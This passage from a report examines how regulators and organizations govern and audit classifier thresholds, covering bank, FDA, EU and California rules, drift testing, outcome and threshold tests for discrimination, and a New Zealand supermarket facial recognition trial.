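| California's SB 53 | Binding on large developers of frontier AI models | No, unless the developer's published framework contains the cut-off |

American bank regulators issued their best-known guidance on models, SR 11-7, in 2011. On April 17, 2026, they replaced it, along with a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The new guidance, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, recommends testing models before use, comparing their outputs with real outcomes and keeping adequate records. Its full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, adds that a bank should document and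 justify any adjustments it makes to customize a vendor's model. A new threshold could count as such an adjustment.

But ignoring the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against unsafe practices and violations of the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and simple rule-based software. Many money-laundering alerts come from fixed rules, such as a limit on cash deposits, so a bank could reasonably conclude that the guidance doesn't cover those rules.

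Part 504, a New York regulation from 2016, requires firms to document the thresholds in their monitoring systems and keep analyzing whether they are still relevant (quoted in Recor, 2021, *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations*). Firms also need a change management process, and CRISIL, a consultancy, says they must catalogue every change to a rule or threshold. The duty to keep reviewing thresholds is especially valuable because it covers settings that nobody has changed.

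The state first proposed a stronger rule, which banned changes made because a firm "does not have the resources to review the number of alerts". That describes U.S. Bank's caps almost exactly. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) places this ban only in the proposal, although Alvarez & Marsal (2017) present it as part of the regulation. The final version requires a firm that finds a need for major improvement to document its plans and let the regulator inspect them. Part 504 does not cover national banks, so it would not have applied to U.S. Bank, Wachovia or TD Bank.

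The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan sets out the changes, how the company will develop and test them, and an assessment of their impact, according to the Federal Register (2024). The current version of the FDA's advice is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that a company can then make the approved changes without seeking a separate authorization for each significant one. For example, a company that sells cancer-detection software could ask for permission to move the cut-off within a stated range, provided the software still finds 95% of cancers in a specified test. A change outside that range would normally need a new authorization if it were large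 enough to affect patients.

This comes closest of the five to the procedure described here, because the company commits to a test before it knows the result. It works best for changes the company can foresee.

### The unsettled position in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Before selling such a system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets requirements for accuracy, human oversight and other matters. Article 3 of the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment under Article 43.

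Schnurr describes a retailer that uses the vendor's own settings page to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. The risks may change even though the code and training data don't. He wants the Commission to clarify, in guidelines still in preparation in June 2026, whether such a change counts as a substantial modification. If it does, the retailer takes on the legal duties of a provider. If the vendor's assessment already allowed for a range of cut-offs, a change within that range probably doesn't count.

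The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires logs that help identify substantial modifications, but it doesn't mention thresholds. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as live facial recognition, the logs must at least record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. An investigator with all of these records still might not know what score counted as a match. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires a technical file describing relevant changes "made by the provider", which wouldn't obviously include a customer's new threshold.

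The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk systems in the listed fields, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030. A company might argue that a new threshold isn't a design change, and keep an old system outside the rules for years.

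The same regulation gives the AI Office, the EU body that supervises certain AI systems, powers to inspect records. Its officials can enter offices, copy files and question staff, and the Office can order a company to retain data or bring in independent experts. These powers would be useful for checking thresholds, provided the company had recorded them.

### California's rule on published frameworks

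California's SB 53 requires large frontier AI developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025).

This duty applies to the document, so a company can raise a biology filter's threshold without triggering the duty if the framework doesn't cover that threshold. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, but they can change a filter that runs alongside a model without modifying the model itself. The law could still help, because Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) lists decision-making responsibilities among the framework's required contents. If a company wrote there that a named officer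 outside the product team must approve every change to a filter, it would have to follow that rule or publicly justify dropping it.

### When there is no time for approval

In the hours after a terrorist attack, a commander can't wait for a forecast and a panel. The bank regulators similarly let a bank with an urgent need use a model before validating it, if the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers extra controls, such as closer monitoring.

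In an emergency, a named commander could change a threshold at once and log a one-sentence explanation. The old setting would return automatically after, say, 72 hours unless an independent approver confirmed the new one. Under this rule, Meta's wartime thresholds, which were still in place after nine weeks, would have come up for renewal many times. At each renewal, the approver should compare the emergency setting with the last one that went through the full procedure, so that repeated emergencies can't move the threshold away from it step by step.

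Automatic expiry can also undo a change that is still needed. If an AI company tightens a filter after discovering a serious bypass, and the approver is on vacation when the 72 hours run out, the filter loosens and the bypass works again. The system should warn the approver and a deputy well before the deadline.

Organizations can also plan changes in advance, as medical device companies do. A police force could agree on an emergency threshold ahead of time, test its error rates and limit its use to a short watchlist of suspects. The commander would then only have to decide whether the emergency is real.

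### Secrecy

Publishing a threshold can help people evade it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals have long split their deposits to stay below that amount. If a fraud office published its cut-off and enough detail about how its score works, it could expect people to adjust their transactions in a similar way to avoid being flagged.

This is a good reason to withhold the number from the public, but not from an auditor. Part 504, for example, lets the regulator inspect records that customers can't see. The office can also publish the date and direction of each change, the approver's position and the resulting error rates. This shows honest claimants that false flags have risen elevenfold and gives fraudsters almost no help in scoring lower. Small groups may need more secrecy, since even an error rate could reveal something about a filter that blocks only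 a few requests a week.

Auditors can't replace the public entirely. They may come to share the agency's view of its work, and a claimant who doesn't know that a threshold exists can't challenge it. The organization should publish the threshold where evasion is difficult, as with face matching.

### Whether the paperwork does any good

A completed form can make a bad setting look justified. Advance approval makes this easier because, as Schnurr points out, providers can choose strategically how broadly to define their initial assessment. A vendor could declare almost every possible cut-off "foreseen" and never have to justify one again. An approver who agrees to every request offers little more protection. An auditor should therefore check how many requests the approver refused or amended, and how often the forecasts were right. Forecasts that consistently underestimate false flags are a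 sign that staff write them to get approval.

Some evidence suggests that records help outsiders correct a practice after the fact. Immigration lawyers used ICE's own records to show that its New York office had almost stopped releasing low-risk people, and U.S. Bank's tests below its alert caps became evidence against it. Both practices had lasted for years by then.

There is much less evidence that approval rules prevent bad settings. SR 11-7 was in force during the last few years of U.S. Bank's caps and throughout TD Bank's freeze on its rules. These failures show that a large bank could ignore SR 11-7's principles for a long time, though the guidance may have restrained other banks that never made the news. None of the five regimes has yet produced a published comparison of how thresholds move with and without its controls. An agency with many local offices could run one by introducing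 the procedure in a random half of them, giving every office the same savings target and comparing the marginal precision of the changes each group makes.

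## Testing whether a threshold has drifted

A change log contains only recorded changes, but a classifier can also become stricter or looser because a supplier updates the model, reviewers relax their standards or different cases start to arrive. How well anyone can detect this drift depends on their access to the system and its data. An auditor inside the organization can rerun the classifier on old cases and investigate cases it didn't flag. A researcher with only the totals has to infer the threshold from flags and outcomes, and an outsider may have only complaints and a regulator's disclosures.

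### Rescoring a fixed set of cases

The simplest test for an engineer with full access is to keep rescoring the reference set, the past cases that the organization uses to judge proposed changes. Suppose the classifier flagged 80 of 10,000 reference claims last year and flags 130 of them now. The increase can't be due to more fraud, because the claims are the same. The engineer should also count the cases that switched in each direction, since 20 new flags and 20 lost ones would leave the total unchanged.

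The police could use the photographs from the National Physical Laboratory's face-matching test as a reference set and retest their software on them after every update. Similarly, *Post-Implementation Testing, Tuning, and Validation* (2021), from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), tells banks to back-test their money-laundering rules periodically by running them on past transactions. CBUAE also wants banks to review their monitoring at least once a year.

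A test for threshold drift has to use the same cases throughout. In *Information and reference requirements for auditing collider classifiers* (2026), a particle physics paper, a new threshold rule also changed which results were compared, reducing them from 200 to 190. Part of the rule's apparent effect came from that change in the results.

Engineers also have to keep the reference cases out of the training data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a system that retrains a model when conditions change, then picks a new threshold to maintain a promised level of performance. When new kinds of cases appeared, choosing the threshold on examples held out of training cut the share of periods below the promised level by about nine percentage points. Using held-out examples didn't help when the meaning of the labels had changed.

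Rescoring checks the software but not the people who review its flags. To check them, a manager can slip old cases with known decisions into their queue. If reviewers passed a message two years ago and now call it harassment, their standard has moved.

### Sampling around the cut-off

A reference set shows whether the threshold has moved, but not whether it is now in the right place. To find that out, the organization has to investigate cases both above and below the threshold. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* explains that banks call investigating the cases below it below-the-line testing.

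Suppose the benefits office flags claims that score 0.70 or more. It draws 400 claims at random from those scoring between 0.65 and 0.70, investigates them all and finds that 36, or 9%, are fraudulent. The standard error is √(0.09 × 0.91 / 400), about 1.4 percentage points. Going two standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 12%. The office can compare this range with the cut-off implied by its own view of the costs.

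| A missed fraud is this many times as bad as a false flag | Implied cut-off | What the sample suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | Don't lower the bar |
| 10 | 9.1% | Too close to call |
| 30 | 3.2% | Lower the bar |

A second sample, taken from just above the threshold, tests whether the threshold is too low. If the office's ratio is ten and only 12 of 400 claims scoring between 0.70 and 0.75 are frauds, the confidence interval for the fraud rate is about 1% to 5%. The threshold is then too low, and the office is investigating people it has no good reason to suspect.

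The band should be narrow. If the office sampled from every claim below 0.70, thousands of claims with scores near zero would far outnumber the frauds near the threshold. The investigators also shouldn't know which side of the threshold a claim came from, since they may look harder at one the software flagged.

Repeating the sample every few months can reveal drift, but detecting small changes requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 9% to 12%, the office would need about 1,600 claims in each sample.

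### Adding up small changes

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, can detect a small, lasting change sooner because it carries evidence over from one check to the next. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses one to monitor the gap between two groups' flag rates. The chart tolerates a gap of 11 percentage points, adds up any excess and raises an alarm when the total passes 10 points. A steady gap of 13 points adds two points at each check, so it triggers the alarm at the sixth check. The paper tested this only on simulated drift. The choice of tolerance matters a great deal, because a gap that stays at 10 points will never trigger the alarm.

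*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) adapts the idea to AI safety classifiers. Its monitor counts events at and near the decision line, compares their rate with the rate in a period without drift, and raises an alarm when enough evidence of an increase builds up. In the test streams, one type of request grew to 30% of traffic. Such a monitor can warn a company that its traffic has changed even if nobody has changed the filter, but staff still have to find out whether the threshold needs to change.

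Some hospitals may use one AI model to judge another's work. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes having clinicians check a random sample and tracking how often they disagree with the judge. If clinicians find that more and more AI-written notes lack follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay level, the judge may have drifted, but the note-writing system or the mix of patients may also have changed. The paper also warns against simply switching off a judge after an alarm, because that could remove a safeguard.

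### Flag rates and hit rates

An auditor who can't rerun the model may still have counts of flags and outcomes. Suppose quarterly flags rise from 1,000 to 1,600 while confirmed frauds rise from 500 to 560. If the claims are otherwise similar, the 600 extra flags yielded only 60 more frauds, a hit rate (or marginal precision) of 10%.

More fraud would also produce more flags, so the auditor needs a separate estimate of the base rate. The office can get one by investigating a few hundred randomly chosen claims a year, whatever their scores. The auditor can also check the overall hit rate, which is the share of flags that are correct. If fraud becomes more common and the threshold stays the same, the hit rate should rise. If flags increase while the hit rate falls, that suggests a lower threshold, unless honest claims have started to look more suspicious.

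### Why average hit rates can mislead

Researchers have used hit rates since the 1950s to look for double standards between groups. The economist Gary Becker proposed the method, called the outcome test. If police searches of Black drivers find drugs or weapons less often than searches of White drivers, the lower hit rate suggests that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

A hit rate can mislead because it averages over everyone officers searched, while the bar concerns only the people they barely decided to search. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a simple example. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, so searches succeed 75% of the time for White drivers and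 50% for Black drivers. The outcome test suggests bias, although the bar is the same for everyone.

This is the problem of infra-marginality, and looking at search rates as well does not always solve it. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two imaginary situations with identical search and hit rates:

| Group | Search rate | Hit rate | Bar in the first situation | Bar in the second situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
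| Red drivers | 71% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| Blue drivers | 64% | 44% | 35% | 25% |

Red drivers face the lower threshold in the first situation, and blue drivers face it in the second. The reversal is possible because officers in the second situation can more easily tell guilty blue drivers from innocent ones.

An auditor who compares years instead of groups can make the same mistake. If last year's frauds were blatant and this year's are subtle, the hit rate can fall even though the threshold hasn't changed.

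### Estimating the bar for each group

Simoiu and colleagues' solution, the threshold test, is meant to estimate the threshold officers use when deciding whether to search. It assumes that an officer judges how likely each stopped driver is to have contraband and searches when that probability reaches the threshold, which may differ by race and police department. For each race in each department, the model estimates the average probability, how widely the probabilities vary, and the threshold. The search rate is the share of drivers whose probability reaches the threshold, and the hit rate is the average probability among those drivers.

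That leaves three unknowns and only two observed rates. The researchers therefore assume that the average and the spread each combine one effect for race with one for the department. With four groups and 100 departments, this leaves 606 unknowns and 800 observed rates. They then fit a statistical model to the rates, pooling information so that small departments don't produce wild estimates.

They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014.

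| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated bar | 95% interval for the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

The hit rates for White and Black drivers are close, but the estimated search threshold for Black drivers is half that for White drivers. The outcome test suggests discrimination against Asian drivers, while the threshold test finds little sign of it. In Raleigh, the two tests give opposite results. Searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than those of White drivers (16% against 13%), yet the estimated threshold was lower for Black drivers (6% against 9%).

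As a check, the researchers replaced race with the day of the week and found only small differences, as expected. The records didn't include the suspected offense, so the researchers couldn't check whether officers suspected more serious crimes when they searched Black and Hispanic drivers, which might justify a lower threshold. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) made the method faster, and researchers have since applied the test to tens of millions of stops across the United States.

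One of the test's inventors later criticized it. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, write that its results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine them. Their alternative uses only the rate at which officers search each group and the rate at which those searches find contraband. If officers search one group more often and find contraband less often, the test concludes that the group faces a lower search threshold. If they search one group more often and also find contraband more often, as in Raleigh, the result is inconclusive.

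This test also assumes that as the probability of carrying contraband rises, the share of drivers who belong to a given group steadily rises or steadily falls. That rules out the second imaginary situation, where the test would give the wrong answer. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption roughly holds in data from lending, education and criminal justice. They applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022, and it indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. The test can't measure how far apart the thresholds are, so an auditor who needs a number still has to rely on a model or sample cases near the threshold.

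*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, by Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, examines when outcome tests work. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, even perfect knowledge of the borderline cases may reveal nothing about bias if decision makers also weigh things the analyst can't see. An officer might search on a 5% chance of a gun but require a 20% chance of marijuana. Hit rates among borderline cases would then differ for a reason unrelated to race.

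### Testing from outside

Much of the best outside evidence on thresholds came from records that organizations never meant to publish, such as the police chiefs' documents in Britain. Outsiders can't count on getting such records, but they can sometimes test the system themselves. A company that uses an AI model could send the same 500 harmless requests every month and count how many the safety filter blocks. If the count jumps from 10 to 40, the cut-off, the definition or the model has changed, though the customer can't tell which. Measuring how many dangerous requests the filter misses is harder, since sending them could get the customer banned.

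Nobody can test a live face-matching system this way without the operator's help, because the person walking past the camera has to be on the watchlist. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) tells forces to test their own cameras by putting officers or other known people on a watchlist. It also says the false alert rate should be 0.1% or less in most situations, a limit far above the rate the Metropolitan Police reports.

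### New Zealand's supermarket inquiry

A regulator can ask for records that the public can't see. Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket cooperative, tried live facial recognition in 25 New Zealand stores from February to September 2024, comparing shoppers with each store's list of past offenders. The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, had recommended a trial and monitored it. His office's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* (2025) found that the trial complied with privacy law, largely because of its safeguards.

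During the trial, the company raised the match threshold from 90% to 92.5%. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* describes this figure as the likelihood that two images match. But if it were an accurate probability, at least 90% of alerts should have been correct, and staff confirmed only 69% (1,208 of 1,742). Some of the other 534 may have been correct alerts that staff couldn't verify. Even so, the figure looks more like a similarity score, and a store manager who took it for a probability would trust the alerts too much.

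The company made the change after misidentifications harmed two people. It also improved the watchlist photographs, the rules for checking alerts and staff training. No further harmful incidents followed, according to the inquiry report as quoted in Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. This is weak evidence that the new threshold prevented harm, because several things changed at once. The result could also be chance. If the changes came halfway through the trial, two incidents occurring at random would both have fallen in the first half one time in four.

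The reported number of misidentifications in Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial rose as more parties counted them. When the trial ended, the company reported one, plus four cases in which staff established the customer's identity after speaking to them. The evaluator it had hired found that staff had wrongly approached nine people, two of whom had to leave the store, according to the company's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024). The inquiry found up to 13 failures of the checking process. Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical guest post that quotes the inquiry report, adds 104 cases with incomplete or unclear notes, for a total of 117 potential failures.

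Unclear notes don't prove that staff approached the wrong person, so 117 is an upper limit on mistaken approaches. About half of the alerts led to an approach, or roughly 870. The share of approaches that were mistaken could therefore be from 1% to 13%, and better record keeping would have narrowed that range more than any statistical method. The company also collected no evidence on whether its system was racially discriminatory, according to Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial*. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that a woman whom staff wrongly removed from a Rotorua store has taken a discrimination claim to a tribunal.

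Webster told the company to update its documented processes and settings to match actual practice. An auditor who read only the documents would miss the difference. The company has since gone further than he recommended. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), published in August, gives the threshold as 93% and commits the company to an annual review.

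An auditor should also check whether the category definition has changed, by comparing the trial's rules with the 2026 rules. Webster's office described the trial's watchlist as limited to people who had engaged in seriously harmful behavior, particularly violence. The 2026 criteria also cover damaging products and trying to steal high-value items. The newer definition may be wider, or it may just describe the old one more fully.

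As in London, deleting the images limits later audits. The stores delete unmatched faces within a minute and matched ones at midnight. The company keeps a record of each alert for three years, so it can track how many alerts staff confirm, but it can't later sample the faces that scored 92%.

### When the tests fail

Most of these tests assume that somebody can establish the truth about each case. A search can settle whether a car contains contraband, but identifying fraud often depends on an investigator's judgment, and even a low error rate can distort the results when real cases are rare. In the sample of 400 claims, suppose investigators catch every fraud but also mistake one honest claim in 20 for fraud. About 19 of the 36 claims judged fraudulent are then honest, and the true share of fraud is about 4% instead of 9%. Having a second investigator judge the same claims independently would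 show how reliable the first judgments are.

Sometimes a flag affects the outcome used to judge whether it was correct. California's unemployment agency counted people who didn't answer its identity checks as fraudulent, so a flag could itself lead to someone being counted as fraudulent. A hospital alarm can instead look false because nurses responded and the patient recovered. A silent trial of a new setting avoids both problems, but a hospital can't ethically ignore alarms it already trusts.

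Labels can also shift when the definition of fraud changes. Suppose the office starts counting careless paperwork as fraud, and investigators now find 80 frauds in the same 400 claims. The share rises from 9% to 20%, which seems to justify a much lower threshold, although the claimants have done nothing new. To avoid this mistake, the office can have investigators label each sample under both the old and new definitions.

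Finally, the people who own the threshold can stop the test, as U.S. Bank did when its samples kept showing that it needed more alerts. Internal auditors with their own budget should run the test instead and report any missed test as a failure. They should also set the sample size, because an owner could make the test useless by choosing a small sample. Four frauds in a sample of 40, for example, would give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 23% for the fraud rate, and the owner could use a range that wide to defend almost any threshold.
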